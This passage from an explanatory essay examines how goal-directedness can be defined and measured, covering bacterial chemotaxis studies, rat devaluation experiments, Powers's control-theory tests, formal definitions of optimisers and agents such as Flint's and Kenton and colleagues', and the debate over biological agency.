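N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. On an open line, half of all random moves go toward the goal, so R is 0.5. If 52 of 100 moves go toward the goal, persistence is (0.52 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.04.

They found roughly this for the bacterium *E. coli*. They used recordings of bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily from one end to the other, and noted every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel.

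For plasticity they changed the usual definition, for a reason that also affects Braithwaite's. Something that wanders at random along a line or across a flat grid will eventually reach any given point, unless a barrier or a repelling force prevents it. With unlimited time, aimless wandering would count as highly plastic. Lee and McShea therefore measured how much the length of the route increases with the starting distance:

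plasticity = 1 ÷ (increase in route length for each extra unit of starting distance)

Something that always heads straight for its goal has a plasticity of 1. For the bacteria, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel. Each extra unit of starting distance added 1.40 units to the route, which gives a plasticity of 0.71. With a line further up the gradient, each extra unit added 1.99 units, which gives a plasticity of 0.50.

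In another test, a man had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Across 40 runs, he first felt the warmth at an average of about 10 centimetres from the source, and his persistence was higher within that distance.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the goal line |
| Man with the heated plate | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.18 |

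Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the man had high persistence and low plasticity. The first conclusion is well supported, but the comparison is weak evidence for the second. The bacteria were in the gradient from the start, while the man often had to search before he could feel any heat, which lengthened his route. The bacterial plasticity figures also include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea doubted that this biased the result, but the missing routes were probably the long ones, especially from distant starting points, and omitting them would make plasticity look higher.

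A marble sliding to the bottom of a bowl of syrup would score 1 on both measures, because every move takes it closer and it never makes a detour. Lee and McShea did not intend the scores to show whether something has a goal. The scores are more useful for comparing similar systems, such as two species of migrating bird, or one person when rested and when tired.

### Devalued rewards and reversed effects

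Okasha notes that researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more strictly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for it. The animal should act differently if the outcome loses its value, and also if the action no longer produces the outcome.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the first criterion in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took some of the rats away from the lever and made them ill after they ate the pellets, until they refused to eat them. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats couldn't have discovered then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what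 they had learned about the pellets.

Adams later found that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after the same treatment. Their pressing had become a habit. Before the illness, a record of lever presses and pellets might not have distinguished the two groups, because pressing brought both groups food they wanted.

The second criterion is harder to test than it seems. Experimenters often give an animal free food to see whether it stops working for it. But Powers showed that a drop in work is what one would expect from a rat that simply controls how much food it gets:

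presses per minute = presses needed per pellet × (preferred pellets per minute − free pellets per minute)

If the rat prefers 6 pellets a minute and each takes 10 presses, it presses 60 times a minute. If it gets 2 free pellets a minute, it presses 40 times, and if it gets 6, it stops. The rat can adjust its pressing in this way without knowing what the lever does.

Reversing the effect of the action is a sharper test. Suppose pellets arrive on their own and each press cancels one. A rat that follows the fixed rule "press more when food is short" will press more as the pellets dwindle, whereas a rat that represents what pressing does will stop. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a similar problem in 1986. They kept chasing their food bowl even though it moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it, so that they could reach it only by walking away from it.

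A thermostat fails in the same way. If an electrician connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it switches the cooler on when the room falls below 20 °C and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat and the chicks compensate for many disturbances, but only while their actions have their usual effects. Dickinson's second criterion therefore extends the range of conditions to include changes in what an action does.

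Flexible detours are weaker evidence of a represented goal, since *Portia* spiders make them by following a simple rule about horizontal lines. To test how far their success depends on the rule, an experimenter could break up the lines along a path that leads to the prey. If the spiders then ignored the path, their detours would be robust only where lines lead to prey.

### Two formal definitions

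Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps this tendency when something perturbs it along the way. The configurations describe the whole system, including whatever it acts on, so the definition does not require separating an agent from its surroundings first.

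Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system. The lowest point is the target and the slopes are the basin. If someone kicks the ball partway back up, it rolls down again. A satellite in orbit isn't an optimising system, because a push puts it in a different orbit and nothing brings it back. By the same definition, a room with a thermostat qualifies, with temperatures near 20 °C as the target set.

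Flint separates such cases by further features that come in degrees, such as whether a very small change to the system would give it a different target. Turning a dial changes the room's target temperature, whereas moving the lowest point of a valley takes a lot of digging. This fits the earlier point about amplification, since the dial is a small part that controls a much larger flow of energy.

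Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents more narrowly, roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system detects to what it does. This definition resembles Dickinson's second criterion, but it applies to any system. They also derive a procedure for discovering agents from data, because people who analyse the safety of machine-learning systems often just assume which parts are agents.

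A ball in a valley is not an agent by this definition, because it would roll downhill in the same way if the slope ended at a cliff. An installed thermostat isn't one either. It changes its action when the room cools, but its policy would stay the same if someone replaced the heater with a cooler.

But people who designed a thermostat for a cooler would have wired it the other way round. If we count the design process as part of the system, it does adapt. The same question arises for Hershberger's chicks, since chicks whose ancestors had lived among retreating food might well walk away from it. Under this definition, whether something is goal-directed therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and a wide boundary includes the history that the robustness criterion was meant to leave out.

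Later work emphasizes such choices more. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues but treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how a system generates actions, models their outcomes and adapts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can describe any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, but that we need a reference frame to say it *meaningfully* has one. It calls the choice of frame arbitrary.

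The thermostat shows dependence on a frame, but the choice of frame isn't always arbitrary. An electrician who wants to know whether an installed thermostat will cope with a cooler should leave its designers out of the system, because they won't be there to rewire it. Once she has drawn that boundary, the answer depends on the thermostat.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes goal-directedness from agency. It ties goals to organisations that maintain themselves, much as Bich does, and argues that such a system can compensate for perturbations without anticipating anything. On this view, the system has a goal but isn't an agent in the full sense.

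### What a goal adds to prediction

Some biologists and philosophers ascribe agency, understood as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity, to every organism, with or without a nervous system. James DiFrisco and Gawne attacked this movement in *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* in 2025. They reject the claim that agency cannot be explained by physiological and developmental mechanisms or by natural selection, and they consider the idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

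In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence, but he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. The robustness criterion makes no such claim. By this criterion, a system has a goal because of how its mechanisms work together, so explaining the mechanisms doesn't show that the system lacks a goal. It is still fair to ask why anyone who understood the mechanisms would mention the goal.

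Braithwaite answered that goals help us predict what we can't yet calculate. Bourrat and Barron (2026) give a similar answer in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. Explanations that mention goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they also risk leaving things out. *Mind Everywhere*, the second part of which appeared in 2026, accepts that causal roles may best explain simple regulation and that natural selection may best explain many adaptations. It defends a broader use of goals because they lead to experiments that other approaches don't.

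A successful prediction that depends on having identified the goal correctly would be a stronger argument for mentioning a goal than the good experiments the idea inspires, because a false idea can inspire good experiments too. Powers tested such a prediction by changing the link between the stick and the cursor, so that the stick had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as in the middle. If the subject's goal is to keep the cursor still, the subject must move the stick to wherever its effect cancels the disturbance. Powers could calculate those positions without knowing anything about the subject's nerves or muscles. The stick followed the predicted curve, the cursor strayed no more than before, and most subjects didn't notice the change.

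Knowing only how far the stick had moved for each disturbance would have led to wrong predictions. If a subject moves the stick 30 millimetres to cancel a disturbance and an experimenter then halves the stick's effect, the subject has to move it 60 millimetres to cancel the same disturbance, but the old rule still gives 30. Powers concluded that an apparent law of behaviour may describe the surroundings more than the organism.

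The goal doesn't predict how large the subject's errors will be. For that, Powers needed the strength of the subject's corrections, which he estimated as at least 30 times the error:

remaining error = disturbance ÷ (1 + strength of correction)

With a strength of 30, about 3 per cent of the disturbance remains. The formula applies only to disturbances slow enough for the subject to keep up with. To predict the effect of faster ones, we need to know the delays in the subject's eyes, nerves and muscles.

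DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this, because Powers's subjects were people, whose goals are not in dispute, and his equations are ordinary control theory, which doesn't need a concept of biological agency. To show that attributing goals adds something to the study of tissues or embryos, a biologist would have to name a variable that a tissue keeps steady, change how the tissue's activity affects that variable, and predict the resulting activity better than existing physiological models can.
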